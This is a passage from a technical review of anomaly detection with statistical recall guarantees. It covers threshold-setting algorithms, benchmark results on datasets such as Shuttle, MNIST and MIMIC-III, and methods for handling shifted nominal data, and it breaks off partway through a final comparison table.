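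| Labelled aliens | Labels needed on average at α = 0.10 | Labelled aliens the threshold may miss | Typical false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 590 | 0 | 23% |
| 93 | 930 | 1 | 18% |
| 181 | 1,810 | 4 | 15% |
| 311 | 3,110 | 9 | 13% |

With unlimited labels the rate would fall to about 9%, the same as for Algorithm 1 with unlimited data.

Labelling also handles aliens that score like nominals. If they make up 30% of all aliens, about 18 of the 59 will be like this, and the lowest of their scores will set a threshold that flags around 95% of nominals. The user then knows that her detector cannot reach the recall she wants without flagging too many nominals.

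The labelled items must be a random selection. The expert would find aliens more often by checking only insects that already raise alarms, but those aliens have high scores, and a threshold based on them would miss the inconspicuous ones.

### Guarantees from a few labelled anomalies

Li, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Wrap*, use the same binomial rule to set thresholds for any existing anomaly detector. They calibrate one threshold on labelled anomalies to limit the miss rate and another on labelled normal items to limit the false positive rate. With both limits at 5% and δ at 0.05 for each, the minimum is again 59 labelled items of each kind. For some time series with only 30 to 40 labelled anomalies, they raise the error limit and δ to 10%.

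In 4,000 simulated calibrations of PAC-Wrap on artificial data and on a set of thyroid records, the miss rate exceeded 5% in fewer than 5% of cases, as the theory predicts. A comparison method was based on standard *conformal prediction*, which controls the error rate on average over possible calibration samples. Its average miss rate was about right, but individual calibrations exceeded the limits nearly half the time. A laboratory that calibrates once and uses the threshold for a whole season needs PAC-Wrap's stronger guarantee.

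If anomalies and normal items overlap too much, no single threshold meets the limits on both misses and false positives. PAC-Wrap can then abstain on items between the two thresholds, or raise the permitted error in steps of 10 percentage points until one threshold is enough. On three benchmark datasets with the DevNet detector, Li and colleagues had to raise it from 5% to 15%, 25% and 35%. A user with a firm recall target would instead keep the 5% limit on misses and accept the resulting false positive rate.

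Some users cannot get such labels. If one item in 10,000 is alien, an expert would have to examine about 590,000 items to find 59 aliens. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) covers alarms in industrial inspection where a new category comes with a few normal images and no labelled anomalies, so any further help in setting the threshold has to come from other categories.

In other applications, the expert may be unable to recognise the aliens. If an unlisted species is almost identical to a listed one, she may label its members as nominal, leaving them out of the labelled aliens. These are likely to be the aliens with the lowest scores, so the threshold ends up too high, and the certified 95% applies only to aliens that she can identify. If the threshold is set just below the lowest score among the labelled aliens, the opposite mistake, labelling a nominal as an alien, can only lower it,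 which can add false alarms but cannot reduce recall.

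## How the method performed in experiments

A user who cannot get 59 labelled aliens has to rely on Algorithm 1, usually with far fewer items than Theorem 1 requires. Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm with samples of realistic size, first on simulated data and then on eight public datasets. Unless stated otherwise, they gave the algorithm the correct α.

### Simulated data

Each simulated item has nine measurements. For a nominal item, all nine come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an alien, three or four of the measurements, chosen at random, have mean 3 instead. This gives 210 kinds of alien, so the aliens do not form one tight cluster.

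The clean and mixed samples each contained n items. Liu and colleagues tried five values of n and five of α, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. In each run they built an Isolation Forest of 1,000 trees, set the threshold using q = 0.05, and applied it to 20,000 new nominals and 20,000 new aliens. The target recall was 95%, and the table gives the average recall.

| α | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 |
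|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.0% | 86.2% | 88.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 82.6% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.10 | 90.6% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.20 | 92.9% | 95.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.50 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Average recall reaches the target when aliens are common, and falls short when they are rare and the samples are small. Even with the same number of aliens in the mixed sample, recall falls as their proportion α falls. In the four combinations with 50 aliens, it is 95.2% at α = 0.50, 93.3% at 0.10, 92.3% at 0.05 and 91.1% at 0.01. Fifty aliens are less informative among 4,950 nominals than among 50, as the theory predicts.

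In the top left corner of the table, where the mixed sample contains a single alien, average recall was 71.0% whether the target was 90%, 95% or 98%. In this case, q hardly affects the algorithm's result. If i mixed items and j clean items score at or below x, then F̂a(x) = i − 0.99j, which is zero or less when i < j and at least 1 when i > j. So q can matter only where i = j.

False positive rates varied widely between runs. With α at 0.01 and 10,000 items in each sample, the average was 5.4%. But the rate was at most 0.6% in half of the runs and at most 1.4% in three quarters of them, so the remaining quarter must have averaged at least 19%. A threshold set from the true distribution of alien scores would have flagged 1.4% of nominals. The threshold in a typical run was somewhat higher than that one and missed more aliens, while in a few runs it was far too low. A user can detect from the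 clean sample that a threshold is far too low, but not that it is somewhat too high.

With α at 0.10, the middle half of the runs had false positive rates between 1.1% and 1.7%. The average was 2.7%, which a few runs with much higher rates would explain.

A higher target makes such runs more common, because a smaller upward error in F̂a is enough to cause one. For the same α and n, a target of 98% gave a recall of 97.5% and an average false positive rate of 8.8%, while a threshold set from the true distribution gave a false positive rate of 3.7%. With a target of 90%, both false positive rates were 0.5%.

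Larger samples also improved the detector itself. The false positive rate at the ideal threshold for 95% recall was 5.2% when the forest was trained on 100 clean items and about 1.5% when it was trained on 500, and it hardly changed with samples larger than 500.

Detecting aliens in these simulations is fairly easy, since the ideal threshold catches 95% of them with few false alarms. The simulations are more useful for testing whether the algorithm finds that threshold. The results did not depend much on the detector. With LODA, the random-projection detector, Liu and colleagues got an average recall of 95.7% and a false positive rate of 2.2% at α = 0.10 and n = 10,000.

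### How far the theorem overstates the sample size

A PAC guarantee concerns the recall that all but a share δ of samples achieve, so average recall doesn't test it. For each combination of α and n, Liu and colleagues instead found the recall that 95 of the 100 runs reached, then calculated the sample size at which Theorem 1 would have guaranteed that recall with δ at 0.05. The table shows the results for 10,000 items in each sample. The third column is calculated from the sample sizes they report.

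| α | Recall that Theorem 1 guarantees | Recall reached in 95 of 100 runs | n that Theorem 1 requires for that recall | Required n ÷ actual n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 85.4% | 9.3 million | 931 |
| 0.05 | 37% | 90.4% | 1.6 million | 155 |
| 0.10 | 67% | 92.0% | 862,000 | 86 |
| 0.20 | 82% | 93.5% | 776,000 | 78 |
| 0.50 | 91% | 94.3% | 379,000 | 38 |

With α at 0.10, for example, 95 runs reached a recall of 92.0%, so the shortfall ε was 0.030. The theorem requires about 862,000 items in each sample to guarantee an ε this small, 86 times as many as the runs used.

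The ratios in the last column are rough because each depends on one of the lowest recalls among 100 runs and the required n varies with the inverse square of ε. At α = 0.10, the shortfall was 0.025 with 5,000 items and 0.030 with 10,000, although more data should have reduced it. The ratio for 5,000 items is 246.

Liu and colleagues observe that the theorem becomes less loose as n grows. At α = 0.01, the ratio falls from 2,750 with 100 items to 931 with 10,000. This is partly because the theorem allows an ε of about 29 with 100 items. No miss rate can exceed 1, so the theorem is bound to look extremely loose at that size.

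### Was the number of aliens fixed?

The theorem assumes that each item in the mixed sample is an alien with probability α, so the number of aliens varies from sample to sample. With 10,000 items and α at 0.10, that number has a standard deviation of 30. Liu and colleagues write that the mixed sample "contains a proportion α of anomaly points", which could also mean that they put exactly 1,000 aliens in every sample.

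The spread of their results suggests that they did. They give a 95% confidence interval for each average recall, and the variance of F̂a at the ideal threshold predicts how wide the interval should be in each case. If the number of aliens is fixed, the variance is

[(1 − α)(2 − α)f(1 − f) + αFa(1 − Fa)] / (nα²)

where f is the false positive rate, here 1.4%, and Fa is 0.05. The table compares the two predictions with the reported intervals for 10,000 items in each sample, in percentage points.

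| α | Reported interval | Predicted, fixed number of aliens | Predicted, random number of aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | ±0.3 | ±0.33 | ±0.64 |
| 0.20 | ±0.2 | ±0.17 | ±0.40 |
| 0.50 | ±0.1 | ±0.07 | ±0.20 |

All three reported intervals match a fixed number and are about half as wide as a random number would produce.

Results on the Shuttle dataset suggest the same thing. With 8,777 items and α at 0.10, a random draw would contain less than 95% of the expected aliens about 6% of the time. The detector separates Shuttle's aliens almost perfectly, so in those samples the threshold would fall among the nominals' scores and flag about a fifth of the nominals on average. The average false positive rate over all draws would then be above 1%, but the reported rate is 0.2%, with an interval of ±0.1 points. This is still an inference from the published numbers. Liu and Garrepalli have released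 notebooks with R code for rerunning the 2018 experiments.

If the inference is correct, the simulations make the algorithm look more reliable than it would be on a real stream, where the number of aliens in the mixed sample isn't controlled. At α = 0.10 with 10,000 items, the normal approximation implies that 95% of samples would reach a recall of at least about 89.6%, compared with 92.0% in the experiment. The theorem would also be less loose than the experiment suggests. The ratio of required to actual sample size would be about 27 at α = 0.10, 15 at 0.20 and 7 at 0.50. The ratio would change less at α = 0.01, where most of the error comes from nominals with high scores.

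The other departure from the theorem, that the forest scores clean items with fewer trees than other items, probably had little effect. At α = 0.10, if this shifted F̂0 by 0.001 near the threshold, recall would change by almost a percentage point. Average recall with 10,000 items was 95.1%, within 0.3 points of the target, so the shift was probably smaller than 0.001.

### Eight benchmark datasets

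Six of the real datasets come from the UCI repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. The other two are MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Liu and colleagues divided the classes of each dataset into nominals and aliens, then built clean and mixed samples of equal size. They used the Isolation Forest for MNIST and the UCI data. For Tiny ImageNet, they trained a neural network to classify the 200 nominal classes and used a 2017 baseline by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. This baseline gives an image a high anomaly score if the network assigns no class a high probability.

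They had no large separate test sets, so they used ten-fold cross-validation. They randomly divided the mixed sample into ten groups, set the threshold using nine of them and applied it to the tenth, repeating this for each group. The table shows average results with α at 0.10 and q at 0.05.

| Dataset | Nominal classes | Items in each sample | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
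| Shuttle | 2 of 7 | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% |
| Page blocks | 2 of 5 | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% |
| Optical digits | 5 of 10 | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% |
| Letter recognition | 2 of 26 | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% |
| MNIST | 3 of 10 | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Landsat | 2 of 6 | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 of 1,000 | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% |
| Covertype | 4 of 7 | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% |

Only Shuttle reached the target. The four smallest samples had the lowest recall, between 89.8% and 90.8%. In letter recognition, the mixed sample contained about 80 aliens, so the 0.05 quantile of their scores depends on about four of them.

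The observation by Liu and colleagues that recall was close to 95% on the four datasets with the largest samples holds for α = 0.40, but at α = 0.10 recall on three of the four was between 91.2% and 93.6%. Covertype had more items than Shuttle but still lost three percentage points of recall, because the Isolation Forest hardly separates its aliens from its nominals. The variance formula above gives a standard deviation for F̂a at the threshold of about 0.05 for Covertype and 0.01 for Shuttle. When the samples are too small for the guarantee to apply, a weak detector therefore reduces recall as well as raising false alarms.

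At α = 0.40, recall was between 94.2% and 95.1% on all eight datasets, including letter recognition, which has 802 items. Compared with α = 0.10, the false positive rate was 9.9 percentage points higher on Landsat, 6.0 points higher on Covertype and 3.5 points higher on Tiny ImageNet, and it differed by less than three points on the other five. On the first three, the rate was lower at α = 0.10 partly because the method missed more aliens.

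For a batch of 1,000 items with 100 aliens, three of the rows in the table translate as follows:

| Dataset | True alarms | False alarms | Aliens without an alarm | Share of alarms that are aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 95 | 2 | 5 | 98% |
| MNIST | 94 | 306 | 6 | 23% |
| Covertype | 92 | 711 | 8 | 11% |

An expert who checks every alarm would look at 97 items for Shuttle and 400 for MNIST. About three in four of the MNIST alarms are false, but the 600 items she could skip contain only six aliens. On Covertype she would check 803 items and find 92 aliens. She would expect to find 80 by checking 803 items at random, so the detector saves her almost no work.

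Raising an already high recall target by a few points often adds many false positives. With α at 0.40, where recall was within 1.5 points of every target, raising the target from 90% to 95% and then 98% increased the false positive rate from 28.6% to 44.7% and 56.8% on Landsat, and from 24.6% to 32.2% and 40.7% on MNIST. On Shuttle, the rate stayed at or below 0.5%. A user with a fixed number of expert hours can make the same comparison on her own clean sample before choosing a target.

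Cross-validation gives a fair estimate of average recall because the aliens in the tenth group are not used to set the threshold. It is less informative about how recall varies between samples. If a mixed sample happened to contain mostly conspicuous aliens, the group held out for testing would too, and measured recall would look normal even though the threshold was too high. The guarantee concerns unlucky samples like this one, so the benchmarks test it less directly than the simulations do.

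### Different results in 2018 and 2022

The two papers report very different false positive rates for the same detector on datasets of the same name. On Covertype, with α at 0.10 and a target of 98%, the Isolation Forest flagged 1.2% of nominals in the 2018 paper and 85.1% in the 2022 paper. The next table compares the rates on the other five UCI datasets, with α at 0.40 and a target of 95%, and includes the 2018 results for LODA.

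| Dataset | LODA, 2018 | Isolation Forest, 2018 | Isolation Forest, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat | 4.6% | 4.4% | 44.7% |
| Page blocks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Optical digits | 14.9% | 14.9% | 21.6% |
| Letter recognition | 14.7% | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Shuttle | 6.1% | 6.0% | 0.1% |

Neither paper explains the difference. The sample sizes differ, but not by enough to account for the change from 4.4% to 44.7%. For Covertype, the 2018 paper doesn't state which classes were nominal, and a different choice could make the aliens much easier to detect. The 2022 paper also describes building a separate forest for each nominal class, which the 2018 paper doesn't mention.

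The first two columns are also surprisingly similar, agreeing to within half a percentage point on five unrelated datasets. Liu and colleagues noted in 2018 that the detectors performed alike, but in the simulations their false positive rates differed by more than this for small samples, even on identical data. With 100 items and α at 0.50, the rate was 8.4% for the Isolation Forest and 12.3% for LODA. Both 2018 columns may come from the same set of scores. If so, the benchmarks do not show that the two detectors perform equally well.

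Recall hardly differs between the papers. At this setting, it was 94.4% to 94.9% in 2018 and 94.2% to 95.1% in 2022 for the Isolation Forest on these five datasets. The theory predicts this for an algorithm that reaches its recall target whatever the scores are. The false positive rates depend on the detector and on how the classes are divided, so users should measure their own.

### What newer detectors achieve

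The Isolation Forest dates from 2008, and detectors have improved since then, especially for images, so Algorithm 1 could achieve lower false positive rates today than those above. Researchers usually report the performance of image detectors as *FPR95*, which is easy to misread because the "positives" are the known items. FPR95 is the share of unknown items that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known items.

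In the terms used for Algorithm 1, FPR95 is therefore the miss rate when the false positive rate is 5%. An FPR95 of 20% means that the detector catches 80% of the aliens while flagging 5% of the nominals, not that it must flag 20% of the nominals to catch 95% of the aliens.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a formula for the case where both sets of scores are normally distributed. Written for anomaly scores with means μ0 and μa and standard deviations σ0 and σa, it is

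FPR95 = Φ((μ0 − μa + 1.645σ0) / σa)

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the nominals have mean 0 and the aliens mean 3. If both standard deviations are 1, FPR95 is 9%, and the false positive rate at 95% recall is also 9%. If the aliens vary more and have a standard deviation of 2, FPR95 is 25%, but the false positive rate at 95% recall is 61%. Aliens from many different species may well vary more than nominals, so a good FPR95 can conceal a large number of false alarms at high recall.

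The detector in that paper, CoOD, divides an image into parts, such as the head, wings and legs of a bird. It checks whether each part resembles the corresponding part of a known class, and whether the parts are arranged in the usual way. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and needs no further training.

One test uses CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species. Half the species in each group of related species are known. The other half, along with any species outside these groups, count as unknown. This test resembles the insect survey more closely than the older benchmarks do, because many of the aliens have close relatives among the nominals. The other main test uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as nominals and four collections of scenes, textures, plants and animals as aliens. The table compares CoOD with MCM, an older CLIP-based detector that compares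 the whole image with the names of the known classes.

| Test | Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Recall at a 5% false positive rate | Upper limit on the false positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MCM | 90.2% | 37.6% | 62.4% | none |
| ImageNet | CoOD | 96.2% | 18.6% | 81.4% | 76% |
| CUB | MCM | 75.4% | 73.0% | 27.0% | none |
| CUB | CoOD | 95.2% | 22.7% | 77.3% | 96% |
| CUB | CoOD with tuned prompts | 98.1% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 38% |

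The last column is calculated from AUROC. At 95% recall, 5% of the aliens score at or below the threshold and a share f of the nominals score above it. At least 0.05f of all alien–nominal pairs are therefore in the wrong order, so f is at most (1 − AUROC)/0.05. The true value of f may be far lower, but calculating it would require the full set of scores.

For the last row, the researchers first tuned CLIP's text prompts on a few labelled images of each known species. That row's 38% limit is well below the 67.3% that the 2017 baseline needed for about 95% recall on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but it suggests that a user with images could now expect far fewer false alarms.

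The improvement may be smaller in other settings. CLIP learned from a very large set of captioned images, which probably included many of the "unknown" birds. An insect that science has not yet described would be a harder test. CoOD also does much worse when aliens share their parts with known classes. On ImageNet classes regrouped to create such cases, its FPR95 was 66.7%, meaning it caught only a third of the aliens while wrongly flagging 5% of the known-class images. These tests cover only images, so users with tables of measurements, as in Covertype, cannot assume a similar gain.

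Speed is less of an obstacle. CoOD processes about 1.5 images per second on one graphics card, compared with 89 for MCM. Scoring two samples of 10,000 images each would take CoOD a little under four hours.

Algorithm 1 can use the scores of any such detector, as long as the detector stays the same after the user sets the threshold. A detector that relies on a pre-trained model has an advantage because the user doesn't need to train it on the clean items she uses to compute F̂0. CoOD does need some known images for reference, about 1% of the training set, and she shouldn't use those to compute F̂0.

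Some newer detectors change while they are in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods that work with an already trained model into post-hoc methods and test-time methods, which use the incoming test items to improve detection. If a test-time method keeps adapting during deployment, the scores of later aliens no longer follow the distribution from which the user computed her threshold, and the recall guarantee does not cover them. She would need to stop the adaptation before scoring the two samples, or choose a post-hoc method.

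## What breaks when nominal data or aliens change after sampling

The insects may change after sampling even if the detector stays the same. Recall is 1 − Fa(τ), so once the user has set τ, only a change in the alien scores can alter it. Changes in the alien fraction or the nominals do not affect it.

The threshold in the earlier worked example catches 96.5% of the aliens and flags 3.5% of the nominals. If aliens rise from 100 to 300 in every 1,000 insects, the share of alarms that are for aliens rises from 75% to 92%, but the number of missed aliens triples from about 3.5 to 10.5. If the nominals change after the user has collected both samples, only the false positive rate changes.

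### New kinds of alien

The guarantee does not cover kinds of alien that first appear after sampling. Suppose 95% of an unlisted species scores above the threshold. A second unlisted species then arrives, and only 40% of its members score above the threshold because it closely resembles a listed species. Once the second species makes up half of all aliens, recall is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40%, or 67.5%.

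Recall can also fall without any new species, because the guarantee covers average recall over all aliens, not recall on each species. If 90% of the aliens in the mixed sample belong to a species that the threshold always catches, and 10% to one that it catches half the time, recall is 95%. If the two species later become equally common, recall drops to 75%.

The number of alarms is a poor way to detect such changes. In the first example, with α at 0.10, a false positive rate of 3% and the second species replacing half of the first, alarms fall from about 122 to 95 per 1,000 insects. They would fall by the same amount if the only change were a drop in the share of aliens from 10% to 7%. To tell the two cases apart, the user needs an expert to label some randomly chosen insects, including ones that raised no alarm.

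### Inputs that an adversary chooses

An adversary who can test items against the system can look for aliens that score below τ and send only those. Recall is then zero, however large the two samples were. Liu and colleagues point out that a PAC guarantee on detecting aliens makes sense only if the aliens come from a well-defined distribution. Here the adversary picks the aliens after seeing which ones score below τ, so adversarial settings need a different kind of guarantee.

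An adversary can also act earlier, by adding conspicuous decoys to the mixed sample. If 90 of the sample's 100 aliens are decoys, a threshold that misses only five of the 100 may miss half of the other ten. Recall could then fall from 95% to about 50% once the adversary stops sending decoys.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that does hold when an adversary chooses the test items. Their algorithm receives labelled training items and the whole batch of unlabelled test items, and it may decline to classify some of the test items. The guarantee limits the rate of errors on test items and the rate of refusals on items from the training distribution. But it assumes that some function in a known class labels every item correctly, so it does not guarantee that the algorithm will catch any share of the items for which no known label is correct.

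### Nominals that differ from the clean sample

A change in the nominals does more damage if it has already happened when the user collects the mixed sample. The subtraction removes nominals according to F0, the distribution in the clean sample. Let G0 be the CDF of the nominals in deployment. The mixture is then Fm = (1 − α)G0 + αFa, and the algorithm computes

(Fm − (1 − α)F0)/α = Fa − ((1 − α)/α) × (F0 − G0)

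Liu and colleagues do not calculate this error, but it follows from their formula. If Δ = F0 − G0 is the additional share of deployed nominals that score above the threshold, the estimated miss rate is too low by (1 − α)Δ/α. With α at 0.10 and Δ at 0.01, that is 0.09. In a sample with 900 nominals and 100 aliens, nine extra nominals score above the threshold, and the algorithm counts them as nine detected aliens. If Δ is about the same at nearby scores, a user aiming for 95% recall gets 86%.

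| α | Error in the estimated miss rate if Δ is 1 percentage point | Largest Δ that keeps the error within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 point | 5 points |
| 0.20 | 4 points | 1.25 points |
| 0.10 | 9 points | 0.56 points |
| 0.05 | 19 points | 0.26 points |
| 0.01 | 99 points | 0.05 points |

Larger samples do not reduce this error. It is also likely to reduce recall, because the detector learned what is normal from the clean sample and will tend to give higher scores to nominals that differ from it. If deployed nominals score lower instead, the threshold drops, which adds false alarms but does not reduce recall.

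Small differences between the samples can shift the share of nominals above the threshold by one percentage point. Suppose 2% of one listed species and 8% of another score above the threshold. In a clean sample with equal numbers of both, 5% of nominals score above it. If the second species is twice as common as the first in the deployment stream, 6% of the nominals there do.

In this example, the proportions of the species change, but the distribution within each species stays the same. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) studies this case, called *open-set label shift*. If the user can work out the new proportions, she can reweight the clean sample to match them, which removes the error. Reweighting does not help when insects of the same species differ between the two samples, for instance because the clean specimens were all older larvae.

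In an extreme version of that case, recall can fall to zero. Suppose the detector perfectly separates aliens from the nominals in the clean sample, but 95 of the 900 nominals in the stream are young larvae, a stage missing from the clean sample, and these score above every alien. With α at 0.10 and q at 0.05, the algorithm sets the threshold so that 95 of the 100 supposed aliens score above it. It counts the 95 young larvae as those aliens, so the threshold ends up above all the real ones.

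A shift this large is visible in F̂a, which is −0.95 at the highest score in the clean sample. There are far more high-scoring insects than α can account for, so either α is too low or the nominals have changed. The user can respond to both by entering a higher α. With α′ = 0.195, which counts the young larvae as aliens, the threshold misses at most nine of the 100 real aliens. A one-point shift is much harder to notice. It would make F̂a −0.09 at that score, and the standard deviation of F̂a from chance variation in the number of aliens among 1,000 insects is about as large.

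Labelling avoids the problem, because a threshold based on 59 randomly chosen aliens does not depend on the nominals.

### Why some assumption about the shift is necessary

*Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) is the main attempt to deal with shifting nominals without labelled aliens. Its motivating case is a Michigan hospital that used a program to predict sepsis. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, the program raised too many alerts, and the hospital eventually turned it off. Patients with a new disease had arrived, but the other patients had changed too. Early in the pandemic only people with urgent needs came in, and patients with planned surgery returned later. A method that treats every difference from past records as a sign of a new disease would also flag many patients who didn't have it.

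Without restrictions on how the nominals can change, no method can do better than chance. Wald and Saria prove this with a pair of problems that produce identical data. For example, suppose half the insects in the mixed sample are green and half are brown, and neither colour occurs in the clean sample. In one stream, the green insects are an altered form of the listed species and the brown ones are aliens, while in the other stream the roles are swapped. Because the data are identical, any method is wrong about one stream to the same degree that it is right about the other, and more data would not help.

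They therefore assume that things that were rare in the past remain rare among the nominals in deployment, and call this the *scarcity of unicorns*. More exactly, the assumption covers every classifier in the chosen class that flags at most a share β of the clean distribution. The share of deployed nominals that such a classifier flags must be within ε_shift/2 of the share of clean items it flags. With β at 0.01 and ε_shift at 0.02, a classifier that flags 1% of past patients can flag at most 2% of the familiar kinds of patient today.

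The assumption suits the hospital because it lets common groups grow or shrink freely. It fails for the young larvae, which were absent from the clean sample and make up more than a tenth of the nominals in the stream. Even when it holds, the subtraction in Algorithm 1 can still be inaccurate. An ε_shift of 0.02 allows a Δ of 0.01, which causes an error of nine points when α is 0.10.

### Flagging as much as possible within a limit

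Wald and Saria consider only classifiers that flag at most a share β of the clean sample, and choose the one that flags the most items in the mixed sample. Suppose the clean sample contains past patients, half emergencies and half planned surgery, and the mixed sample contains new records that are 85% emergencies, 10% planned surgery and 5% a new disease. An ordinary classifier trained to distinguish new records from old ones can do well by flagging emergencies, because they have become more common. Setting β to 0.01 rules this out, because flagging emergencies would flag half of the past patients. The best remaining choice is to flag the patients with the new disease, if the measurements distinguish them.

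With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the ordinary classifier would also give the highest scores to the new disease, because no past record looks like it. The constraint matters when the data or the model is limited and the classifier mainly fits the large groups.

To see why the rule works, let A be the share of the mixture that a classifier flags and f the share of deployed nominals that it flags. Its overall error, counting both missed aliens and false alarms, is exactly

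α − A + 2(1 − α)f

The user can estimate A from the mixed sample. She cannot measure f, but under the assumption it is close to B, the share of clean items that the classifier flags. The error is therefore small if A is large and B is small, and she doesn't need to know α to look for such a classifier, because α is the same for all of them. The first part of Wald and Saria's Theorem 4.3 turns this into the bound α − A + 2(1 − α)(B + d), where d measures the shift. (The factor 2 is in the appendix proof but missing from the theorem as printed.)

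The second part of the theorem covers finite samples. Let h* be the best classifier in the class and β* the share of clean items that it flags. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the overall error of the chosen classifier is at most

error(h*) + 4ε_shift + 2(β − β*) + R0 + Rm + √(2 ln(1/δ)) × (1/√n0 + 1/√nm)

Here n0 and nm are again the sizes of the two samples. The *Rademacher complexities* R0 and Rm measure how well classifiers in the class can fit random labels, and they shrink as the samples grow. The theorem also requires β to exceed β* by at least R0/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n0)), so that sampling error does not exclude h*.

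The theorem bounds overall error, not recall at a level the user chooses. The difference is large when aliens are rare, because a classifier that flags nothing has an overall error of only α. With 10,000 items in each sample and 95% confidence, the terms in the bound that depend only on sample size add up to about 0.089. If α is 0.05, a classifier that misses every alien can therefore still satisfy the bound.

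A user could still derive a recall guarantee from the theorem, since the miss rate is at most the overall error divided by α. For 95% recall at α = 0.10, the overall error would have to be at most 0.005. Even if h* makes no errors and the complexity terms are zero, meeting that limit takes more than 3 million items in each sample, compared with about 1.26 million for Theorem 1 with q at 0.025. 4ε_shift would also have to stay below 0.005, which leaves very little room for the shift the method is meant to handle.

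Mansouri and Ben-David, who also measure overall error, calculate how much clean data such a shift requires. They assume that some classifier in the class makes no errors and that the clean sample contains every kind of nominal that occurs in deployment. Let r be the smallest value, over all groups of items, of a group's share of the clean distribution divided by its share of deployed nominals. The required clean sample grows as 1/r, while the mixed sample need not grow. If young larvae are 10% of the nominals in the stream but 1% of the clean distribution, r is at most 0.1 and the user needs about ten times as many clean specimens. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid this increase in general.

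The problem becomes much harder if the clean data may also contain kinds of item that no longer occur in deployment. The number of items needed can then grow exponentially with the number of measurements, even when a clear margin separates nominals from aliens.

### Tests on hospital records and mouse cells

Wald and Saria could not get good results by applying their rule directly. A model trained to flag as many mixed items as possible learns to flag nominals too, because most of the mixed sample is nominal. Their practical method, CoNoC, instead minimises flags on the clean sample while requiring the model to flag at least a set share of the mixed one. It trains a model for each of several shares. Among the models that flag less than 1% of held-out clean items, it picks the one that flags the most held-out mixed items. Training uses smooth approximations of the error counts, which the theorem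 does not cover.

The experiments tested CoNoC on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, and Tabula Muris, which contains gene activity in individual mouse cells. In each repetition, one diagnosis or cell type was the alien category. For every other category, a random share between 10% and 100% went into the clean sample and the rest into the mixed one. Aliens made up about 7.5% of the mixed sample for MIMIC-III and between 1% and 24% for Tabula Muris. The table gives the average of the AUROCs reported for each repetition.

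| Method | MIMIC-III | Tabula Muris |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to distinguish the two samples | 79% | 87% |
| The same with weights to correct for the shift | 81% | 87% |
| CoNoC | 84% | 90% |

CoNoC had the highest AUROC in 12 of 15 repetitions on MIMIC-III and in 6 of 8 on Tabula Muris. The improvement is consistent but modest. An AUROC of 84% or 90% does not usefully limit the false positive rate at 95% recall. When Wald and Saria removed the shift, CoNoC was no better than the other methods. All the methods did poorly when aliens made up less than 0.2% of the mixed sample, and Wald and Saria left those categories out of the reported experiments.

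The tests also suggest that estimates of α become unreliable when nominals shift. An estimator that assumes no shift, applied to the ordinary classifier, was off by an average of 28% of the true α on MIMIC-III and 660% on Tabula Muris. The share of items that CoNoC flagged, used as an estimate of α, was off by 44% and 76% on the same datasets. Neither estimate would be safe to use as α′ in Algorithm 1.

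The user must also choose β. If it is too low, the method cannot flag the aliens that resemble past items, and if it is too high, the model can flag familiar groups that have grown. Wald and Saria suggest using knowledge of the application to choose it. A hospital could also compare its past records with those of a second hospital where no new disease has appeared, and measure how much more common rare kinds of patient are at the second hospital. This helps only if the shift between the hospitals is at least as large as the one the user expects.

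### Extensions to graphs and large neural networks

*Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (Chung, Chaudhari et al., 2024) applies the same constraint to graphs, such as networks of products that customers buy together. Its method, RECO-SLIP, also trains the model to predict which items are linked. Linked items usually belong to the same category, so this helps separate aliens from nominals in the mixed sample.

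On five datasets, RECO-SLIP had an AUROC between 71% and 95%, compared with 63% to 88% for a classifier trained to distinguish the two samples. One dataset had a natural shift rather than a simulated one. It contained robotics papers from before and after 2007, when the subject category "systems and control" first appeared. RECO-SLIP reached 71% there and the ordinary classifier 63%. Most of the improvement came from the constraint, since removing link prediction lowered the figure only to 70%. On the four datasets where Chung and colleagues could vary the shift, RECO-SLIP ranked first on average when the shift was large or small, but a method designed for graphs without shift did better when there was none.

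Theorem 4.3 guarantees little for large neural networks, which can fit even random labels and therefore have a high Rademacher complexity. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) instead analyse a simplified case in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*: a linear model with more parameters than training items and normally distributed data. They prove that when aliens are rare and the nominals have shifted enough, within certain limits, the constrained model has an AUROC above 90% with high probability, while a classifier trained to distinguish the two samples falls below 50%.

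The practical method, CoLOR, trains one network with a separate output for each candidate share of aliens, so it doesn't need a separate model for each. One test used SUN397, a collection of photographs of places. The nominal data were indoor scenes, in different proportions in the two samples, and the aliens were one type of outdoor scene at a time. Aliens made up about 7% of the mixed sample.

| Method | AUROC with shift | AUROC without shift |
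|---|---|---|
| ARPL, which does not use the mixed sample | 71% | 84% |
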